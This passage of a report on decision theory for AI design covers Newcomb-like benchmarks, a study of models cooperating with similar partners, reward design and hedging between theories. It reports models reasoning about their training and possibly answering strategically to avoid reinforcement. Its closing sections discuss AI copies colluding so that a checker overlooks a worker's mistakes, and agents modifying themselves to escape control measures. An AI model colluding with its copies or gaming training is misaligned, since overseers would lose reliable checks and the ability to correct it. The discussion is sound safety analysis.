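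The correlations can't distinguish between these explanations. Among Anthropic's flagship models, attitudes correlate with release date as closely as with capability, so anything that changed steadily from one model to the next would fit the data equally well. A better test would train copies of one model on different texts, or with different grading rules, and compare their attitudes. The Kimi experiment did this for one grading rule.

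### Playing against a similar model

Most AI agents will meet partners that resemble them without being exact copies. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, studied how nine language models respond to such partners in five games. In the main experiment, each model played a one-off prisoner's dilemma after learning how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The researchers collected ten answers for each decision. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

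Six of the nine models, including Kimi K2.6 as released, always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and GPT-4o mixed its choices throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its answers at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores.

Kundu and colleagues propose a rule that captures much of this behaviour. Let b be the chance that the other player would switch strategy if the agent did. With the basic payoffs from the Kimi experiment, an agent that considers cooperating when both would otherwise defect can expect

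b × 1 + (1 − b) × (−1) = 2b − 1

When b is above one half, this is more than the 0 it gets from mutual defection. At b = 0 the rule reduces to ordinary game theory, in which each player changes its strategy alone. At b = 1 the players are exact copies, and the rule favours the strategy that is best for an agent if everyone follows it. Kundu and colleagues offer the rule to describe how models behave. They point out that a causalist would defect at every score, because it would regard the similarity as only a correlation.

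The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated for their own benefit. Another model checked each piece of reasoning for 17 possible justifications. Getting the most for oneself was important at every score, while concern for the players' total welfare was rare. The argument that similar reasoners will make the same choice became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96% of the texts.

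This looks like EDT, but the models' cooperation depended little on whether the score was evidence of anything. Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from one of ten sources, including tests of moral judgement, a set of Newcomb-like problems, and sequences of random die rolls or coin tosses. The source made little difference, although an evidential agent has no reason to cooperate with someone because their coin tosses matched its own. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 identified the random sequences as irrelevant, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when such a score reached 100%.

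The same problem arose with real scores. When Kundu and colleagues calculated similarity from how often two models gave the same answers to a hard test of expert knowledge, the scores were low and the models almost always defected. When the models read each other's answers and explanations on the same test and judged their similarity themselves, they gave much higher scores and achieved about 62% of the possible gain from cooperating, up from about 2%. The models and the test were the same in both cases, so the way similarity was measured determined whether they cooperated.

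### What stated attitudes predict

The Kimi experiment gives some reason to take benchmark attitudes seriously, since the model's play and its stated views changed together. But a model can give the answer a theory recommends without using the theory's reasoning. In an informal test in early 2026, seven leading models all took one box in Newcomb's problem. The tester then replaced the million with $1,001. For a predictor that is 99% accurate, Grok 4 correctly calculated the EDT values as about $990 for one-boxing and $1,010 for two-boxing, but still took one box. DeepSeek V3.2 got the same results and switched to two-boxing. DTBench would give their original answers the same score, although only DeepSeek's choice followed EDT when the amounts changed.

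A model's training scores are even weaker evidence of its views if it reasons about how its answers will change it. In the Kimi experiment, a model that wanted to keep its evidential views could have defected in all 16 answers, which would have left nothing to reinforce. It would have scored the same as a model that had come to accept CDT. Models sometimes reason about how developers test and reward them. OpenAI found that, by the end of reinforcement learning focused on capabilities, this reasoning had become so elaborate in some scenarios that it was hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training. The reasoning can also be mistaken. A model may correctly recognise an alignment test in which it should refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that following instructions earns reward.

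Benchmark questions also state the facts that make a choice Newcomblike, such as that a predictor is reliable or that the other player is a copy. An agent at work would usually have to notice such facts for itself. In the similarity study, nearly all the models defected when nobody mentioned similarity, including those that later cooperated fully at high similarity scores. A model's attitude on DTBench is therefore evidence about what it will do once it believes that its choice is correlated with someone else's. The benchmark doesn't test whether the model will form that belief, or do so on good grounds.

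## The designer's own decision theory and the designer's own goals

Choosing a decision procedure for an AI is itself a decision, so the designer needs a decision theory to evaluate it. If she accepts causal decision theory, her choice is easy when the predictor will examine the finished machine, because her code will cause the forecast. Her choice changes if the predictor made the forecast before she wrote the code.

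### A timeline for the builder

Suppose a designer finishes an AI's code on Tuesday and the AI faces Newcomb's problem on Friday, with a 99% accurate predictor. If the predictor examines the finished AI on Wednesday, a designer who follows CDT builds a one-boxer.

Now suppose that on Monday the predictor studied the designer and her methods, predicted what she would build, and filled the closed box or left it empty. Nothing she writes on Tuesday can change what is in the box. According to CDT, a two-boxing AI will earn $1,000 more than a one-boxing AI whatever the box contains, so she builds a two-boxer. The predictor probably foresaw this, in which case the AI gets only $1,000.

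A designer who follows EDT builds a one-boxer in both cases, because what she builds is evidence of what the predictor expected on Monday. A designer who follows UDT does the same, because building one-boxers is the best policy to choose before observing anything. The two designers disagree if they look inside the box before writing the code. After seeing the million, the EDT designer builds a two-boxer, while the UDT designer still builds a one-boxer, provided that the predictor's forecast was about what she would build after seeing the million.

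| When the predictor makes the forecast | CDT designer builds | EDT designer builds | UDT designer builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, from the finished AI | One-boxer | One-boxer | One-boxer |
| Monday, from the designer | Two-boxer | One-boxer | One-boxer |
| Monday, and the designer has since seen the million | Two-boxer | Two-boxer | One-boxer |

An evidential designer doesn't always build an evidential AI, either. If the AI will see into both boxes and the predictor will examine its finished code, then under EDT the designer should build an agent that leaves the thousand behind, because such agents end up much richer than EDT agents. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) notes that neither CDT nor EDT recommends itself in this sense, though a designer could also let the AI modify itself. Many people who favour one-boxing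 seem to reason more like the UDT designer. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers were evidentialists, and many accepted that their reasoning also supports one-boxing when the boxes are transparent.

The agent that a CDT agent would build is nicknamed "Son of CDT". According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, this agent takes one box if the predictor examined it directly, and both boxes if the predictor examined its CDT maker and inferred what the maker would build. Any agents it builds use the same cut-off, the moment when the original CDT agent wrote the code.

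A CDT agent that can rewrite its own code at seven o'clock is in the same position as the designer. It would write an exception to one-boxing for predictors who examined it at six, if such problems are common enough to justify the extra work. By CDT's reckoning, becoming a plain one-boxer at seven doesn't cause any of the money that a predictor left at six, and only gives up $1,000 each time. Some people doubt that the agent would bother with the exception, because a plain one-boxer would win more, but a CDT agent picks its successor by the winnings that the choice causes.

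This cut-off could matter to an AI company. A causal designer's choice of design affects every copy the company will release, so she has a reason to make the copies cooperate with one another when that serves her aims. A rival company's AI may reason much as hers does because both companies trained on similar text, but her design doesn't cause that resemblance. Unless the rival system can examine hers and respond, a causal designer would build an AI that defects against it. An evidential designer might build one that cooperates, if her choice is good evidence of what the rival designer will choose.

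### Whether the dispute matters to a designer

In an online exchange about decision theory and AI, a participant sympathetic to CDT argued that AI safety researchers have little need to settle the philosophers' dispute. Philosophers ask what makes a decision rational, whereas designers ask which algorithm to install, and the rival standards all seem to recommend installing a one-boxer.

Designers with different decision theories will build the same AI only if the predictor responds to the finished AI. If the forecast or the resemblance came before the designer built the AI, her theory changes what she builds. The participant later allowed that the theories might also disagree when agents cooperate without causal contact.

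A defender of UDT replied that the philosophers' question and the designers' question are the same, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for a person and a calculator. A person who delegates a decision to a machine, an AI that builds another AI, and someone who trains her own habits are all choosing which procedure will run. If choosing by CDT leads each of them to pick a procedure other than CDT, then CDT seems a poor account of how to decide.

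The CDT sympathiser answered that a standard can be correct even if it recommends that people not follow it. Utilitarians often say that people who constantly calculate utility produce less of it, and few critics think this refutes utilitarianism. UDT also has a fault, since it sometimes requires an agent to do what the agent knows will make things worse, such as taking a box when it can see the bomb inside. The sympathiser thought this was the greater fault, but admitted having little more than intuition to support that.

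The comparison with arithmetic doesn't settle the matter. People can check a calculator because they already agree on what the right sum is. Causal decision theorists and their opponents disagree about the right choice in Newcomb's problem once the boxes are filled, and a machine that one-boxes doesn't show who is right.

### Which theory the reward carries

The rewards a designer uses to train an AI can introduce a decision theory of their own. Oesterheld studies this with approval-directed agents, which choose whatever act will get the highest score from an overseer. The overseer, which may be a person or a program, represents the reward function and scores each act by estimating how much value will result, as the designer measures value.

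A system in which an overseer scores an agent's acts contains two decision theories. The agent uses one to work out which act will get the best score. The overseer uses the other to estimate the value of an act, either given that the agent took it (EDT) or as if something outside the situation had set it (CDT).

Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, and the overseer sees how much money the agent got. The score is then the payoff, whichever decision theory she holds, because once she knows the payoff, she learns nothing more about it from the agent's choice. The agent faces the ordinary problem with points in place of dollars, so a CDT agent takes both boxes and an EDT agent takes one.

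Now suppose the money goes into a secret investment and the overseer sees only what the agent did. An evidential overseer gives 900,000 points for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing. Even a CDT agent then takes one box, because its choice causes the score. A causal overseer who thinks the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty gives 500,000 points for one-boxing and 501,000 for two-boxing, so even an EDT agent takes both boxes.

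| Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Overseer sees the payoff | Overseer sees only the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| CDT | EDT | Both boxes | One box |
| EDT | CDT | One box | Both boxes |
| EDT | EDT | One box | One box |

Oesterheld proves that the pattern holds generally. The agent's decision theory determines what the agent does if the overseer's observations of the world determine her estimate, but the overseer's decision theory determines it if she bases her estimate only on the agent's act.

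An overseer who accepts causal decision theory and sees only the agent's act faces a dilemma. After the agent has taken one box, she agrees with evidentialists that it has probably earned a million, so her most accurate estimate of its earnings is 900,000. But if she uses accurate estimates as rewards, the agent will behave as EDT recommends. She must either base rewards on estimates she knows are inaccurate or accept an agent that, in her view, weighs its options wrongly.

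Designers who want the overseer's decision theory to govern the agent's choices should have her score each act before she learns anything new about the world. For example, a person might rate a written plan before anyone carries it out. Scoring this early makes the rewards less accurate, which may slow learning. If the overseer looks at both the act and its results, the designer needs to align both the overseer's decision theory and the agent's. The proof covers single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world, so it doesn't show which theory an agent will learn.

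### CDT with beliefs about being simulated

A designer could also keep CDT and change what the agent believes about itself. Suppose the predictor makes his forecast by simulating the agent. An agent in front of the boxes then can't tell whether it is the real agent or the simulation. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to supply the million. If it is real, taking one box costs $1,000. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate the advantage of one-boxing for an agent that thinks both equally likely:

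0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

So a CDT agent takes one box, as long as it would care about the real agent's money even if it were the simulation. It only needs to assign a probability just above 0.1% to being the simulation.

The exact probability the agent assigns to being the simulation matters more when the predictor is less accurate. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he fills the closed box at random. If it lands tails, he simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. His forecasts are right 75% of the time. How confident should the agent be that it is the simulation?

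- "Halfing" keeps the coin's probabilities at one half each. Only a tails toss produces a simulation, and the agent is then equally likely to be real or simulated, so the answer is 1/4.
- "Thirding" gives equal weight to each position the agent could be in: real after heads, real after tails, and simulated after tails. The answer is 1/3.

With the usual sums, halfers and thirders both take one box. If the open box holds $400,000, always taking one box is still the better policy, averaging $750,000 against $650,000 for always taking both. But a halfer calculates that taking one box has an expected gain of 1/4 × $1,000,000 = $250,000 and an expected cost of 3/4 × $400,000 = $300,000, and so takes both. A thirder calculates a gain of $333,333 and a cost of $266,667, and so takes one.

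Cooper and colleagues extend thirding to cases in which nobody runs a simulation. They show that if the forecast changes smoothly with the agent's policy, there are always beliefs about being part of the predictor's reasoning under which a CDT agent can ratify the policy that is best in advance. Roughly, the agent gives this possibility more weight when the forecast responds more strongly to its policy.

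These beliefs make the best policy permissible, but they don't always single it out. In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who must choose twice, with no memory of the other occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Each time, Theodora behaves as if she had simulated Dorothea's choice three times and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if she alone defects and nothing if she alone cooperates. She thinks she has six chances in seven of being one of the simulations. Three policies are then ratifiable:

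| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.08 |
| About 36% | 1.68 |
| About 88% | 2.19 |

Cooperating 88% of the time is the best policy in advance, and cooperating 36% of the time is the worst. Dorothea needs some other reason to choose between them.

The approach can fail completely if the forecast responds abruptly, as it would if a predictor rewarded only agents whose probability of one-boxing was exactly one half. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one such problem, no reasonable beliefs about where the agent is make the best policy acceptable to CDT. By "reasonable", they mean that the agent gives some probability to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise. Their results also require the agent and everything that depends on its policy to randomise independently, and they show that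 they can't drop this assumption.

A causalist might also question how Cooper and colleagues define the best policy in advance. They judge a policy as an evidentialist would, by the average outcome given that the agent has it. If a predictor went by an agent's DNA at birth, a causalist of any age would still want to commit to taking both boxes. A designer who wants to set the right beliefs also has to know how forecasts respond to the agent's policy, the same thing she would need to know to calculate the best policy directly.

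### Hedging between theories

A designer who isn't sure which theory is right might choose the procedure that does well according to whichever theory makes the choice matter more. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that altruistic people who hedge like this should usually follow EDT, even if they think CDT is much more likely to be correct.

In a version of Newcomb's problem with medicine instead of money, the open box contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the closed box contains ten doses or none. With a 99% accurate predictor, EDT values taking one box at 9.9 lives and taking both at 1.1, a difference of 8.8. CDT favours taking both by one life. For someone who is 99% confident in CDT and 1% confident in EDT, weighting the theories by confidence still favours taking both boxes, because 0.99 × 1 is more than 0.01 × 8.8.

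But the universe may contain many agents who reason similarly and face similar choices. Under EDT, taking one box is evidence that they will too, which raises the stakes. Under CDT, the choice doesn't affect what they do. Suppose one person's choice raises the probability that each of the others takes one box by one percentage point. With 1,025 such agents, the stakes for EDT rise by a factor of 11.25, to 99 lives. The two sides are then equal, since 0.01 × 99 = 0.99, and with any more agents the comparison favours one-boxing.

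In the timeline, if the predictor studied a causal designer on Monday, hedging would change which AI she builds. A one-boxing AI is worth $979,000 more than a two-boxing one according to EDT, and $1,000 less according to CDT. If she hedges by weighting these amounts by her confidence in each theory, then even without considering distant agents, she should build the one-boxer unless she gives EDT a probability below about 0.1%.

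MacAskill and colleagues give several reasons for hedging between EDT and CDT. If the open box held $980,000 and the closed box $1,000,000 or nothing, EDT would be indifferent between the options at 99% accuracy, while CDT would favour taking both boxes by $980,000. Even someone 90% confident in EDT should surely take both. If the open box were empty, CDT would be indifferent, and even someone 90% confident in CDT should surely take only the closed box. Neither theory alone explains both judgements. They also imagine a book from the year 10,000 that proves which theory is correct and costs $5. It seems reckless not to buy it when lives are at stake, but both theories imply that it is better to save the money and act at once.

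All of this requires a common scale, because without one we can't say that 8.8 lives according to EDT outweigh one life according to CDT. MacAskill and colleagues propose that both theories use the same values for outcomes, because they differ only in which probabilities they use. One objection is that this unfairly favours EDT, because more will nearly always be at stake according to EDT once many similar agents exist.

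MacAskill and colleagues reply with a case where less is at stake under EDT than under CDT. An altruist chooses between $10,000 for charity in an open box and a closed box that may contain $20,000. His evil twin faces the same choice with half the money, and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes the charity's work. The stakes are $10,000 under CDT, but only $4,800 under EDT, because whatever the altruist does is evidence that his twin is doing it too. So the common scale doesn't favour EDT by definition. But they expect such cases to be rare, so EDT would still nearly always win in practice.

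A causalist can accept the shared values and still refuse the comparison. She thinks the lives EDT adds to its total aren't benefits of her choice, so their number gives her no reason to hedge. The rule for hedging is also a decision theory, which someone could be uncertain about too. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that this threatens an infinite regress, and defend only the conditional claim that if people should hedge, they should usually side with EDT. They add that the same argument works for FDT, which also counts correlations between agents. The wager could therefore survive even if a case like XOR blackmail refuted EDT.

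### Whose winnings count

So far, this report has assumed that the designer and the AI have the same goals. Success criteria measure how well an agent does by its own values, and the designer's values may differ from the AI's.

The twin prisoner's dilemma shows that an AI can succeed by its own measure without serving its designer's goals. Suppose two copies of an AI negotiate for different customers, and mutual defection wastes both customers' money. The designer then gains when the copies cooperate. Now suppose one copy does a task and the other checks its work, and both would get higher rewards if the checker overlooked mistakes. The copies again do better by cooperating, but at the expense of the people who rely on the check. Judged by the AI's own score, a decision procedure that succeeds in the first situation also succeeds in the second.

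Some researchers therefore want AI systems that forgo such gains. A "myopic" agent, for example, cares only about reward in the current episode of training, and the hope is that it won't behave well now just to gain power later. *Open Problems with Myopia* uses a button to illustrate the difficulty. Pressing it gives an agent 1 point in this episode and takes 10 points from the agent in the next, so a myopic agent should press it. But if the agents in successive episodes reason alike, each can infer that its predecessor probably made the same choice it does. It then expects 0 points if it refrains and 1 − 10 = −9 if it presses, so it refrains, as it would if it cared about future episodes.

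The essay's suggested remedy is a "dumb decision theory". An agent with this theory would always defect against its copies, take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, never wonder whether it is in a simulation, and never turn itself into another kind of agent or build one. CDT meets several of these conditions, but not the last. A CDT agent expects to do better in later problems if it modifies itself, for the same reason that a causal designer builds a one-boxer. A designer who chose CDT to prevent collusion would also have to stop the agent from modifying itself in this way.

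One reader of the essay had a "sense of doom" about a world whose safety depends on keeping AI systems dumb in some respects while they surpass people in others, and thought that ensuring this might be about as hard as giving them the right goals. Another answered that such an agent needn't be stupid, since it might think that agents that cooperate with their copies are giving up utility for nothing. A third expected ordinary policy-gradient training to produce the desired defections, as it did in the Kimi experiment, but doubted that training could stop an agent with long-term goals from modifying itself.

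The argument for building agents that cooperate with their own copies is that agents that can't will waste resources whenever they meet those copies, which harms their users. If an AI shares its designer's goals, whatever it gains by cooperating also serves her goals, so she has no reason to make it forgo those gains. The argument for making it forgo them is that designers can't yet be sure of an AI's goals, and using a second copy to check the first is useful only if the two don't collude.

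Which of these considerations is stronger depends on how confident the designer is in the AI's goals and how much she would lose from collusion. Suppose she gains 1 from cooperation if the goals are right and loses 99 from collusion if they are wrong. She should then build cooperative agents only if she is more than 99% confident that the goals are right. She can't work out how confident to be, or how much she would lose, by comparing how much different agents earn.
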